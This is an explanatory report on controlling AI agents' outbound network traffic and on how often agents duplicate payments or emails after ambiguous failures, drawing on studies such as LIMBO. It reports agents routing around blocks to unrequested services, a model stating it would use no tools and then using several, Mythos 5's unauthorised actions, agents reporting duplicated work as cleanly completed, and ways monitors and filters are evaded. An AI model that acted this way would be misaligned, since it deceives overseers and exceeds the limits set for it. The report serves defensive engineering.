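In the forumai results, the model named r.jina.ai in its reasoning in 42 of the 47 cases, so a monitor set to look for the service could have caught most of them. A monitor looking for Alibaba's name would have caught none of the 74 requests to the file proxy. Foma calls this backwards, because the monitor detects the real leak and misses the invented address. Arguably this is better than the reverse, since the leak is more serious. But a monitor would probably let the leak through, because using a popular page-reading service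 looks like normal work.

A stricter monitor could flag any plan to try a cache, a mirror or a proxy. That would have covered about 70 of the 74 runs, but it would also flag agents that look for a working copy of a public page, which most developers would want them to do. The monitor couldn't separate the two cases because the reasoning doesn't include the destination.

This can happen even when the model's reasoning is honest. In the forumai runs, the model planned to try another source and then did so. The plan was accurate but incomplete, since the model had not yet produced the address. In the Cohere run, by contrast, the model wrote that it would use no tools and then used several. The forumai failure also differs from the Mythos 5 incident, where the reasoning discussed the outside systems but misjudged them. Better reading of the reasoning might help with a mistake like that one, but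 it can't recover an address that the model has not yet written.

A check on the tool call can compare the host in the address with everything the user and earlier tool results have mentioned. One developer, who built a tool that blocks requests to unmentioned hosts, examined 187 such requests from controlled tests and found that none of the addresses had a source anywhere in the agent's context.

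Checking for one known bad address is less reliable. The forumai team needed three rounds to suppress the behaviour inside the model, because the model kept producing the address in forms that the earlier fixes did not cover. In a side-by-side test, a warning in the agent's standing instructions did not stop the requests, which might be expected if the model selects the address only as it writes the call.

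## How does an egress filter decide what may leave, and what does it miss?

An egress filter allows connections only to destinations that the operator has listed as necessary for the task (the allowlist). It refuses all others, a rule that engineers call default deny. The operator therefore doesn't have to list every address that a Qwen3.8 model might invent, which nobody could do in advance. The same rule applies to invented addresses, mistyped addresses and calls from installed software.

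An egress filter works only if all the agent's traffic passes through it and it can read enough of each request to decide whether to allow it, and both conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

### A single way out

The filter is usually a proxy, a program that receives requests and forwards the ones it permits. The easiest way to route an agent's traffic through a proxy is to put the proxy's address in environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. simedw, who describes a production system at the AI company V7, tried this first. Most web software follows these variables, but a program can ignore them and connect directly, bypassing the filter.

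V7 solved this by removing every other route. Each agent run gets its own virtual network, with a firewall that allows traffic only to the proxy. The variables remain only to help ordinary programs find the proxy, and a program that ignores them fails to connect. In some configurations, OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, turns off networking in the agent's container entirely and passes requests to the proxy through a private local channel.

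The sandbox should not look up names either. To reach `registry.npmjs.org`, a program normally first queries a name server (a DNS server) for the matching numeric address, and that query is itself a message to an outside machine. The lookup also separates the name from the address, so a filter that checked only the name could approve a request that then went to an internal machine. At V7 the proxy does all the lookups, checks the name and address together, and connects to the address it checked.

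### What the proxy checks

Suppose an agent runs npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages, and npm requests a package. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a set of checks that goes roughly as follows:

1. The proxy looks for a rule that matches the host, the port and the program making the connection. If it finds none, it refuses.
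2. It looks up the host's numeric address and refuses if this is an internal address that the operator has not declared.
3. It decrypts the request and compares the method and path with the rule. The method is a word that tells the server what kind of operation to perform: GET reads something, POST submits something, and PUT and DELETE replace and remove things. The path is the part of the address after the host.
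4. It adds any credentials the request needs and forwards it.

The program check in step 1 is useful because different programs need different destinations. The agent has to reach its model, but a script in a downloaded package does not. OpenShell records a fingerprint of each program's file when the program first runs and refuses the program's connections if the file later changes. However, a rule can cover more programs than intended. For example, npm is a script that runs inside another program, Node.js, so a rule for npm has to name Node.js and therefore covers every other JavaScript program the agent runs. A rule can also cover programs that a listed program starts.

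Step 3 is optional, and many filters leave it out.

### Why an upload can look like a download

Most web traffic is encrypted. A filter between the agent and the server can usually read the server's name as the connection opens, but not the method, path or contents of the request. Downloading a package from `registry.npmjs.org` and publishing one there therefore look the same to the filter.

By default, Claude Code's built-in filter checks the requested host name and does not inspect encrypted traffic, according to Anthropic's documentation. E2B, which rents sandboxes to developers for running agents' code, also filters web traffic by host name. Codex has a "limited" mode that permits only request methods that read data. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that this mode disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't tell whether an encrypted tunnel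 is being used only to read data.

To check the method, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate in the server's name, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs in the sandbox accept this only if they trust the authority that signed the proxy's certificate, and different programs keep their lists of trusted authorities in different places. simedw has to set five variables to cover the common cases. If one is missing, some program fails with a certificate error, and the quickest fix is to turn off certificate checking. An agent may well find that fix by itself and write it into the code it is producing.

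Some programs accept only one particular certificate and will reject the proxy's no matter what the operator does. Tuist's *The network is the open side of the sandbox*, which describes a filter for the company's agent framework Condukt, reports that the setup took many weeks of work and that operators must still configure Java programs themselves. On E2B, the proxy's certificate can change when a paused sandbox resumes, so a program that loaded the old one at start-up may start failing partway through a job.

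The proxy is also one more place where a reply can get lost. At V7, when a connection to the model provider broke mid-reply, the proxy closed its side without reporting an error, and the agent's software waited for text that would never arrive. V7's proxy now sends an explicit error instead. Connections could also die silently. By default, Linux takes about two hours to detect this, if it checks at all, so V7 set its proxy to check within seconds. Adding a proxy to prevent unintended calls can therefore create more of the ambiguous outcomes that lead to duplicate calls.

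Even when a filter decrypts traffic, a request that only reads data can still leak information. A rule that permits only GET would not stop requests like those to r.jina.ai if the host were on the list. The method also doesn't always show whether a request reads or changes data. Services that use GraphQL, a query language for web services, usually receive both kinds of request as POST, and the difference is in the body. OpenShell has a separate check that reads the body of such requests. The proxy that handles GitHub traffic for Claude Code's cloud sessions blocks GraphQL entirely, and Anthropic notes that common commands for working with pull requests and issues fail as a result.

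### Internal addresses and credentials

Cloud servers usually get their own credentials from the internal address 169.254.169.254. Package downloads and documentation pages don't require it, so most filters treat it as a special case. OpenShell blocks it even if the operator's rules allow it. A filter has to check the numeric address as well as the name, since an ordinary-looking name can resolve to an internal machine.

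According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's filter blocks a name that leads to a local or private address, even when the name is on the allowlist. OpenAI calls this check best-effort and recommends a second control at a lower level where someone might tamper with name lookups. OpenShell and Claude Code instead let a company's internal service through if the operator has listed its exact name. This is sensible because many agents need an internal package server, but it relies on whoever writes the list to get it right. Both of these filters would stop misconfigured tests from reaching a live customer database unless somebody had listed it for another job. Even then, Claude Code's sandbox would probably stop the tests by accident, because most database software ignores the proxy settings and so can't connect.

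OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent writes can use any credentials in its environment. It is safer to give the sandbox a placeholder, a string that looks like a key but grants no access. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only when a request goes to the right service. If the agent sends the placeholder to an invented address, the recipient gets only the placeholder.

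The proxy must decrypt the request to replace the placeholder with the real key. If a Claude Code user sets up placeholders without decryption, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the key is not exposed. The operator must also specify which hosts may receive the key. E2B accepts a rule as broad as `*.com`, but warns that it would then send the key to every matching site the sandbox contacts over an encrypted connection. In Claude Code, most placeholder entries that name no hosts apply to every host on the allowlist.

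Keeping the key outside the sandbox prevents an agent from leaking it but not from misusing it. If the agent sends the $40 card charge twice, the proxy attaches the payment key both times.

### Five requests from a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent only needs to install JavaScript packages and call its model. Its allowlist could have two entries. The first adapts an NVIDIA rule that gives one program read-only access to the npm registry. NVIDIA publishes that rule for NemoClaw, its package for running an agent inside OpenShell. The second entry follows the limits that NVIDIA sets on calls to its own model service.

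| Host and port | Program | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org`, 443 | Node.js, which runs npm | GET |
| `integrate.api.nvidia.com`, 443 | The agent | GET `/v1/models` and POST `/v1/chat/completions` |

With every check switched on, the filter would treat five requests like this:

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| npm downloads a package from the registry (GET) | Allowed | The host, port, program and method all match the first entry |
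| npm publishes a package to the registry (PUT) | Refused | The host matches, but the entry permits only GET |
| The agent fetches a file from an invented Alibaba storage address | Refused | No entry names the host |
| A test script queries 169.254.169.254 | Refused | No entry names it, and the filter would block it even if one did |
| The agent sends its prompt to the model (POST) | Allowed | The request matches the second entry, and the proxy swaps the placeholder for the real key |

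Publishing a package can do real damage, as the Mythos 5 incident showed, but not every filter would block the upload. One that checks only server names would let it through, and so would OpenShell with its default settings, because its method and path rules start in "audit" mode, which logs a violation but forwards the request anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to find out whether the rules fit the agent's normal traffic, then switching to "enforce". If the operator forgets to switch, OpenShell will keep forwarding unauthorised uploads.

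The invented address is the easiest case because the filter can block it without knowing about Alibaba or Qwen. But when the agent learns that a request was refused, it chooses something else to do, as it did in the forumai runs. A strict filter may therefore cause more strange requests than a loose one, though it also blocks them.

An explicit refusal helps an agent recognise that a request was blocked. OpenShell replies to a request that breaks an enforced rule with status code 403 and a description of the violation. An agent or harness that recognises this reply knows that the request never reached the service, so it has no hidden side effects to check for. On E2B, a blocked connection can appear to have opened when seen from inside the sandbox, because the firewall has to accept a connection before it can decide whether the destination is permitted. An agent that then receives no answer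 can't easily tell whether the request was blocked or whether it reached the service and the acknowledgement was lost.

The call to the model carries far more information than the other permitted request. Its prompt sends the model's provider everything the agent has read so far, which may include source code and customer records. The path rule keeps the agent from using the provider's other services, but no allowlist can keep the prompt's contents from leaving unless the model runs locally.

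### What the products do before anyone changes a setting

Four widely documented products have very different default egress rules. Two of them come in local and cloud versions, and the defaults also differ between versions.

| Product | Network access by default |
|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | Closed |
| Codex in the cloud | Open during setup, then closed while the agent works |
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Open, because the sandbox is off |
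| Claude Code in the cloud | Limited to a long built-in allowlist, plus a few routes that bypass it |
| OpenShell | Closed except for the hosts in its policy |
| E2B | Open |

These defaults apply to the commands an agent runs, and other tools may follow different rules. Codex's search tool, for example, reads from an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, even when commands have no network access.

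Local Codex blocks network access by default, but turning it on can allow more than the user expects because the network filter has a separate switch. A user whose package download fails may turn on network access alone, which gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. If the filter is also on, commands can't reach any outside destination until the user adds it.

In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts have full internet access so they can install what the project needs, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Codex then removes any stored secrets and starts the agent offline. This solves the package problem, since the agent no longer needs an allowlist entry for the registry. The setup phase is still exposed, because code that runs during installation has access to both the secrets and the internet.

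Claude Code's sandbox takes more effort to turn on but is less abrupt once it is running. The list of permitted domains starts empty, and in the ordinary interactive mode Claude Code asks the user about each new one. But if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, unless an administrator has changed a setting to make Claude Code refuse to start. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so the web-fetching tool and locally installed tool servers follow separate rules. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may propose rerunning it outside the sandbox, with or without a prompt to the user depending on the permission mode. Administrators can forbid this with another setting.

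E2B probably allows outbound traffic by default because its customers are developers building their own products, who may want a sandbox that works at once. Developers who list permitted domains must also tell E2B to deny all other traffic. E2B then allows all traffic to 8.8.8.8, Google's public name server, so that lookups work. This exception doesn't appear in the list of permitted destinations, and a deny rule doesn't remove it, though a separate setting does.

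Egress filters differ in how they resolve conflicting rules. If an allow rule and a deny rule both match a request, Codex denies it and E2B allows it. A team that moves its list from Codex to E2B could therefore reopen a destination it had deliberately blocked.

Makers usually justify these controls as protection against attackers. GitHub is unusual in also citing "surprising behavior from Copilot" as a reason for the firewall that its Copilot cloud agent runs behind by default. The default setting matters more for unintended calls than for attacks, because only operators who expect trouble, such as an attack, will look for the setting.

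### What a working filter lets through

An egress filter decides where requests may go, but many harmful requests go to allowed destinations. An agent with access to GitHub can put private code in a public repository, and one with access to a payment service can charge the wrong customer. simedw points out that a firewall that allows the model provider's address also allows every operation the provider offers there. Rules about methods and paths can limit which operations are allowed, but the false police tip would have passed almost any filter that let the agent submit forms on that site.

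Some permitted names also cover more than the operator intended. Large storage and delivery services host many customers on the same machines, and E2B warns that allowing one host name there can also allow access to others. The built-in list for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes `*.amazonaws.com`, which matches many services and storage areas belonging to Amazon's customers. The list has no Alibaba addresses, so it would block Qwen's invented requests, but it would allow many requests from a model that had learned the same habit in training environments that stored their files on Amazon. OpenAI's optional preset for Codex in the cloud has about 70 domains, including `google.com`, `azure.com` and `github.com`. Such lists save users from having to work out what a build needs and still block most invented addresses, but they are much weaker protection against sending data to the wrong account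 on a popular service.

A narrow list can instead block calls the agent needs. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, OpenShell's built-in policy works for Claude Code, only partly covers another agent called OpenCode, and blocks Codex from reaching its own model until somebody writes a policy for it. The filter's response to calls that nobody asked for can also matter. V7 found that Claude Code could hang if its start-up calls got a reply in an unexpected form, so the proxy now answers them immediately with "not found".

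When a filter breaks ordinary work, people make exceptions. Docker, a tool for running software in containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic's documentation explains how to exempt it. An exempted command runs with the user's full access and no network filter. One broad exemption can undo a carefully written allowlist, and developers tend to add such exemptions in a hurry and forget them.

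NVIDIA suggests starting with a minimal policy and using the log of refused requests to find what is missing. OpenShell can also hold a new destination for a person to approve. But an approved destination stays open for the life of the sandbox, so a person who approves a dozen requests in an afternoon ends up with a broad list.

Fitting the list of allowed domains to each job would be better. At V7, each run carries a short-lived token that the proxy uses to identify the customer and the domains the run may use. In one Claude Code mode, the model names the hosts a command needs, and a second model reviews them along with the command. If the second model approves, the hosts become reachable for that command only.

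Tuist argues that lists of hosts are the wrong tool because whether a request is safe depends on what the agent is doing. Its filter applies fixed rules first and can pass the remaining requests to a model, which allows or denies each one using the last few messages of the session as context. If the model doesn't answer in time, the filter refuses the request. Tuist acknowledges that a general-purpose model adds between half a second and two seconds to a request, costs too much to use on every request, and can be misled by the same planted instructions as the agent it supervises.

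This approach has two further problems when the danger is an accident. To save time, Tuist's filter caches each decision by host for the rest of the session, so an approval can carry over to a later request with quite different contents, which loses much of the benefit of judging requests in context. A model that reads the agent's recent messages may also adopt the agent's mistaken view of its situation, as Anthropic's reasoning monitor would have done with Mythos 5. A fixed list doesn't have this problem, so a model seems more useful as an extra check on requests the list permits than as a replacement for the list.

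A filter can do little to constrain agents that need an open connection. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Traffic has also sometimes got past filters meant to stop it.

### Checking that the filter is on

A month after its July report on the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to let hacking evaluations connect only to the model's API, to keep the API keys outside the environment, and to check the configuration before every evaluation. It has also set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

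An egress filter needs to be checked again whenever its settings change. On E2B, an update to a running sandbox replaces its network rules instead of adding to them. If a developer sends an update with only one new setting, E2B clears every earlier allow and deny rule and returns the sandbox to open access without an error.

A filter can also fail to work from the start. InsiderLLM tested several ways of blocking a local agent's network access on Ubuntu Linux, and two failed silently. One used systemd, the program that manages background services on most Linux systems. The machine accepted systemd's network-blocking settings for a user's own services, but all the traffic still went through. The other was a firewall rule meant to restrict only the agent's user account, which instead interfered with the closing of every other user's connections. The open-source tool agent-sandbox had a similar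 fault, which its developers found themselves. Version 1.0 let users configure a network filter but silently fell back to a different mode, which left the filter "inert in practice" until the next version.

These faults are hard to notice in normal use because an agent that makes no unintended requests behaves the same whether or not the filter works. The operator therefore has to test the filter with a request that it should refuse. The test also needs a request that should succeed, since a machine with no working network would fail the first request too. A third request should ignore the proxy settings and try to connect directly, to confirm that the proxy is the only way out.

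How the filter is tested also matters. On E2B, the tester has to look for a real reply from the destination, because a blocked connection can appear to open. In Claude Code, commands that a user types usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test commands. Codex includes a command for testing any program under its sandbox.

All this takes minutes, and a script can repeat it before each run. Before its riskiest tests, Anthropic also asks testers to have the model itself examine the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This should happen on machines without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, while people watch closely.

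Apart from the filter, Anthropic also asks that prompts phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies even if such a claim can turn out to be false. It also asks testers to confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another one.

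## How often do agents repeat an action that has already taken effect?

Egress filters don't stop duplicate charges, so a customer can pay twice if an agent retries a payment after a timeout. Li found in September 2026 that the best models almost never repeat an action that took effect but whose acknowledgement was lost, though they do so more than half the time when the first request is still in progress.

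### A simulated company that records every effect

Li's test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services that a company's agent might use: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Each service has a tool contract, which specifies how it handles repeated requests, whether an agent can check if an action took effect, and what delays to expect. For example, the billing service accepts an idempotency key, but the email service does not. A sent email can also take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. One social platform has no way to list posts, so an agent can't check whether a post went out.

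The agent receives one of twelve types of task, such as billing two or three customers and notifying the finance team. The longest is an urgent software fix that requires about ten changes across five services. Besides using the services, the agent can wait, ask a simulated on-call operator for help, and file a final report that lists any operations it is unsure about. Every instruction ends by asking that each action happen exactly once.

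LIMBO then injects one of twelve faults into one chosen call. Four are timeouts: the service never runs the request, runs it but loses the reply, runs it 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or runs it after a delay of between 40 seconds and two hours. Two are code 500 server errors, one with a hidden side effect and one without. In another fault, a batch of database rows times out halfway through, and in another, the network delivers a request twice. The other four, such as a rate-limit refusal or an outage, return an error that makes it clear that nothing has happened.

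At the end of each run, a program compares what the task required with a ledger of every effect, including those the agent later undid. No language model acts as a judge. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, in a minimal harness and in three production ones (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The basic duplicate rates come from 7,484 of these runs, all in the minimal harness.

### Why the faults come in pairs

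Li's test uses matched pairs of cases that differ only in whether the timed-out request ran, which is hidden from the agent. An agent that always resends, or never does, can therefore do well in only one case of each pair. To do well in both, the agent has to find out what happened or choose an action that is safe either way.

*Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) tested five models on 81 software engineering task templates. According to Li, the models retried blindly about half the time, sending a request again without checking whether the first one had worked. They did better when they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. A blind retry creates a duplicate only if the first request worked, so this figure doesn't measure how often duplicates occurred.

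### Duplicate rates for four faults

The table shows how often Li's agents duplicated an action after each fault. The six stronger models are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The two weaker ones are Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
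|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service returned an error | Code 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it (late commit) | Timeout | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| It took effect twice (redelivery) | Success | 74% | 75% |

Li tested a ninth model, the older GPT-4.1, but left it out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs. GPT-4.1 duplicated an action in 83% of the runs where a check would have shown what had happened.

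After a timeout, the stronger models nearly always checked whether the earlier action had taken effect. If the charge was on the customer's record, they went on to the next step. The weaker models skipped this check more often, especially after a 500 error, which probably looks more like a definite failure than a timeout does. In one recorded run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received a 500 error and immediately sent the email again, although the first had gone out. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 produced most of the duplicates behind the stronger models' 8% rate. The other four produced duplicates in at most 1% of all the runs in which a check would have shown whether the action had taken effect.

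This check fails if the first request commits late, after the agent has looked. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a product announcement on LinkedIn and the request timed out. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement and published it again. The first request also took effect, ninety seconds after the agent sent it, and the company had two announcements. The check would have prevented a duplicate if the first post had gone through on time and only the acknowledgement had been lost. Li also proves that checking alone cannot guarantee a single effect if the first request may still be in progress for an unknown length of time.

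Some agents waited before trying again, but not long enough. In all 123 runs where the agent waited at least a minute and then resent the request, it created a duplicate. Almost all of these runs involved services whose records take time to show recent changes. For example, the agent read in the tool's description that a sent email takes up to two minutes to appear, so it waited two minutes after the error. But the email went out after the error, so the wait always ended too early. Agents that never resent the request had duplicates in 1% of 84 runs.

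GPT-6 Astra had the lowest late-commit rate, at 25%, compared with 72% for Grok 4.7. In one recorded run, Astra asked the on-call operator about the missing LinkedIn post. The post had appeared by the time the operator answered, 15 simulated minutes later.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) told models that a call to create an item had timed out and that a check for the item had returned "not_found", then asked them to retry, stop, wait or leave the matter unresolved. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 93% of 384 decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%. The models weren't ignoring a warning, because the prompts did not explain that the item might still appear. Listing "retry" first among the options lowered the retry rate by 17 to 27 percentage points, which suggests that the choice was not carefully considered.

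GPT-5.6 Sol looked much safer in a similar test, where it left the matter unresolved all 128 times, but it created duplicates in 65% of its late-commit runs in LIMBO. The tasks and settings differed, so the results don't contradict each other. A model that makes one cautious choice may still resend the request later in a run of up to 40 tool calls.

In redelivery, the agent sends one request and receives one success, so it has no reason to be cautious. All eight models had a rate of 74% or 75%, which suggests that the services determined the result. In about a quarter of the runs, the service recognised the repeat by its key or the action was idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

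Li's statistical analysis also indicates that a better model helps much more with lost acknowledgements than with redelivery. The choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation for faults that a check could resolve, but only 8% for late commits and redelivery, where the tool contract accounted for 81%. Duplicates fell sharply when Li changed the contract so that every service accepted a key.

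The agents rarely repeated an action unless the fault was ambiguous. They created no duplicates in runs without a fault, and created them in only 0.4% of runs after a clear refusal or outage. They completed 99% of the tasks in which the request had never run, so they weren't avoiding duplicates by giving up. But they showed no extra care when a mistake would be permanent. After an ambiguous fault, they sent an email or comment again without checking in 9.6% of runs and repeated a reversible action without checking in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

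### Reports that everything went well

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 basic runs that produced a duplicate. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a manager reading the report would have no reason to look for a second charge.

After redelivery, the agent reports incorrectly but honestly, because it saw nothing unusual. After a late commit, the agent had seen the timeout and decided to resend the request, so it could have listed the first request as uncertain. This would not have prevented the duplicate, but it would have helped someone find it.

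### Does the instruction matter?

Most people who ask an agent to bill a customer don't tell it to do so exactly once. Li removed that instruction, kept everything else the same, and compared 1,098 new runs with the originals. Across six models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% after late commits. The rate barely changed for redelivery, as one would expect.

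The weaker models depended on the sentence much more. On faults that a check could resolve, their rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the stronger models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. LIMBO's main figures are therefore probably too low for ordinary instructions, especially with cheaper models.

When Li deleted the notes about delays from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of 216 runs. Explicitly warning that an action was not idempotent did not reduce duplicates, and rewording the standing instructions made almost no difference.

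### Harnesses and automatic retries

The choice of harness had little effect on the duplicate rate. With the same faults and largely the same models, the rate was 26% in the minimal harness, 27% in Copilot CLI, 29% in Hermes and 30% in Codex CLI. These results don't show that all harnesses are equally safe, because Li gave them shared instructions and, where possible, restricted them to LIMBO's tools, which removed some of their usual differences.

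Li added a layer below the model that behaved like a typical client library, resending a request up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit refusal. With this layer, exactly-once success (completing the task without duplicating anything) fell from 72% to 50%, averaged over four models. If the service had charged the card but the acknowledgement was lost, the layer charged the card again and passed the model the second reply, which looked like an ordinary success.

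The layer removed most of the advantage of a better model. GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 51%, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 48%. Even a model that reliably checks after a timeout can't do so if it isn't told that a timeout occurred.

An operator could easily mistake this change for an improvement, because the agents still completed every task, made fewer tool calls (6.6 per run instead of 8.7) and finished in less than half the simulated time. Only the ledger showed the extra charges. A more selective layer, which resent requests only after a rate-limit refusal or a temporary-unavailability error, barely changed the results, because in LIMBO those replies mean that the request did not take effect.

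### What the simulation cannot measure

LIMBO's percentages apply to runs in which a fault has occurred, but most real calls succeed. If one payment in 10,000 committed late, for instance, a duplicate rate of 56% would mean about one double charge in every 18,000 payments. Li does not estimate how common these faults are in practice. A company could measure this for its own services if its logs record what happened to a request after the caller gave up.

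Some of the figures also depend on how Li built the services. The 90-second delay is a modelling choice, and of the eleven kinds of action that would create a duplicate if repeated, only two accept a key. Li thinks many real services are no better. A company whose services all accept keys should still expect a redelivery rate far below 74%.

The test also has only twelve types of task, so the figures for single models are imprecise. The 95% interval for Astra's late-commit rate runs from 13% to 42%, and an observed rate of 0% on the faults that a check could resolve is consistent with a true rate of up to 9%. The ranking of the four faults is much more reliable than the exact percentages, at least for the stronger models.

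### One model, two runs, one double payment

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to send $200 on Venmo to each of a user's eight coworkers and then email them. The apps were simulated, so no real money moved. The first payment, to a coworker called Alex, went through, but the agent received a 500 error that did not show whether the payment had succeeded.

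The model, task and fault were the same in both runs. In the first, the agent looked at its past payments, found the $200 to Alex and paid the other seven coworkers. In the second, it sent the payments again, starting with Alex, before checking anything. Alex received $400. The extra payment emptied the user's Venmo balance, so the agent paid the last coworker from the user's card.

Both runs passed all eleven task requirements. The grading program checks who received money and whether each payment was $200, and a second $200 payment to Alex meets both conditions. Across 16 models, about a fifth of the runs in which a repeated action took effect twice still passed.

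Lia and Roy Dipta also counted how often agents mishandled such an error, usually by resending a request that had already worked. They flagged this fault in 54% of all runs. The app refused the repeat in about half of the flagged runs, and the action took effect twice in 41% of them, or roughly 22% of all runs. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 5 created duplicates in about 29% of its runs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 4% and GPT-6 Astra in 3%.

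The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 19%, although in LIMBO it had duplicated only 1% of the actions whose outcome it could have checked. The missing "exactly once" sentence probably explains some of the gap, but removing that sentence from LIMBO had only a small effect on strong models. The two tests differ in other ways too. Lia and Roy Dipta told their agents to act on their own and never ask anyone to confirm. Their agents also worked by writing short programs, and rerunning one after an error may repeat every payment it had already made.

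## Can an agent make a retry safe by checking first?

In the first of the two Venmo runs, the agent looked through its past payments before sending anything again, and paid each coworker once. Checking works when the first request has finished and the record the agent reads is up to date. If the request may still be in progress, an empty record doesn't show that a retry is safe, and more checking won't help unless the agent knows how long a request can take.

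### The verify-before-retry procedure

A developer can leave the check to the model or build it into the harness, where it runs every time. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put it in a wrapper around the agent's tools. After a timeout or another ambiguous error, the wrapper follows these steps:

1. It waits briefly and runs a read-back.
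2. If the read-back shows that the action took effect, the wrapper reports success to the model and sends nothing.
3. If the read-back shows that the action did not take effect, the wrapper sends the request again.
4. If the read-back is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again, and after a fixed number of rounds it reports failure.

The read-back has to cover the whole result. One of the two test tasks was to record an invoice, and a fault could leave a row in the database without the amount. A check for the row alone would have passed even though the invoice was incomplete.

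The test covered 300 runs with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on simulated services. At the highest fault level, the unwrapped agent duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. The wrapper cut both figures to 20%. It would probably help an ordinary agent less, because the unwrapped agent had instructions to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys, which the wrapper sends.

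Mansoor and colleagues also tried a wrapper that checked whether an action had worked but never sent it again. In a separate set of runs, it produced duplicates 20% of the time, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for blind retries. It also completed slightly more tasks than the full wrapper. Most of the benefit therefore came from discovering that an action had already worked. The wrapper cannot correct for the out-of-date records that the simulated services sometimes returned.

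### When the read-back gives the right answer

How much a check helps depends on when the fault happens. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared blind retries with verify-before-retry on four workflows, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Each faulted run was paired with a fault-free run of the same task, so the recovery rates below count only cases in which the agent completed the fault-free run.

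| When the fault happened | Recovery with blind retries | Recovery with verify-before-retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply arrived | 43% | 75% |

If the change never began, the agent can safely retry without checking first. In the last row, the change took effect but the acknowledgement was lost, so a check can detect it.

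When a change is interrupted partway, the agent has to repair something as well as find out what happened. All the recoveries in the middle row came from one workflow, a cloud release. The check found the new version already in place, so the agent skipped that step and switched the traffic over. In the other three workflows, the check did not lead to a repair. For example, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked later attempts, and the check did not detect a partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again. Sah and colleagues added verify-before-retry after their main study, so these figures are exploratory.

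The record the agent checks also has to be current. Li looked at runs in which the acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before resending. The duplicate rate was 0.8% when the service's records showed changes immediately and 13.4% when they lagged.

A read-back can be useful even when duplicates are impossible. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent runtime just after an action had taken effect but before the runtime could record it. The simulated service prevented duplicates by refusing repeated requests. In 100 trials with the read-back off, the runtime could never determine whether the action had happened, but with the read-back on, it could in all 100. An agent needs this information to report truthfully what it did and to decide whether to start the next step.

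### A request that takes effect after the check

Suppose the $40 charge times out, and the payment service does not accept idempotency keys. The agent checks the customer's record after 20 seconds, finds no charge and retries at 30 seconds.

| Time | What the agent does and sees | Charges if the first request was lost | Charges if it was still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The request times out | 0 | 0 |
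| 20 seconds | The read-back shows no charge | 0 | 0 |
| 30 seconds | The agent retries and receives a success | 1 | 1 |
| 90 seconds | The agent has moved on | 1 | 2 |

The read-back at 20 seconds was accurate in both cases, because no charge existed yet. The second charge appears a minute after the retry.

Checking more times or waiting longer between checks does not make a retry safe in general. Li proves this in Proposition 1 of the LIMBO paper for an action that is not idempotent on a service without idempotency keys. The proof covers every recovery rule that relies only on what the agent can observe. If a rule always completes the task within some time T when the request was lost, it always produces a duplicate when the original request takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout, where λ is the lag before the service's records show a change.

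The proof compares the two cases in the table:

1. If the first request was lost, the task gets done only if the agent sends the request again. A rule that always finishes within T must therefore resend by then.
2. Now suppose the first request is still in progress and will take effect after a delay δ, which is longer than T + λ. Up to time T, every read-back gives the same result as if the request had been lost.
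3. The rule relies only on those observations, so it resends in this case too.
4. The original request then takes effect as well, and the customer pays twice.

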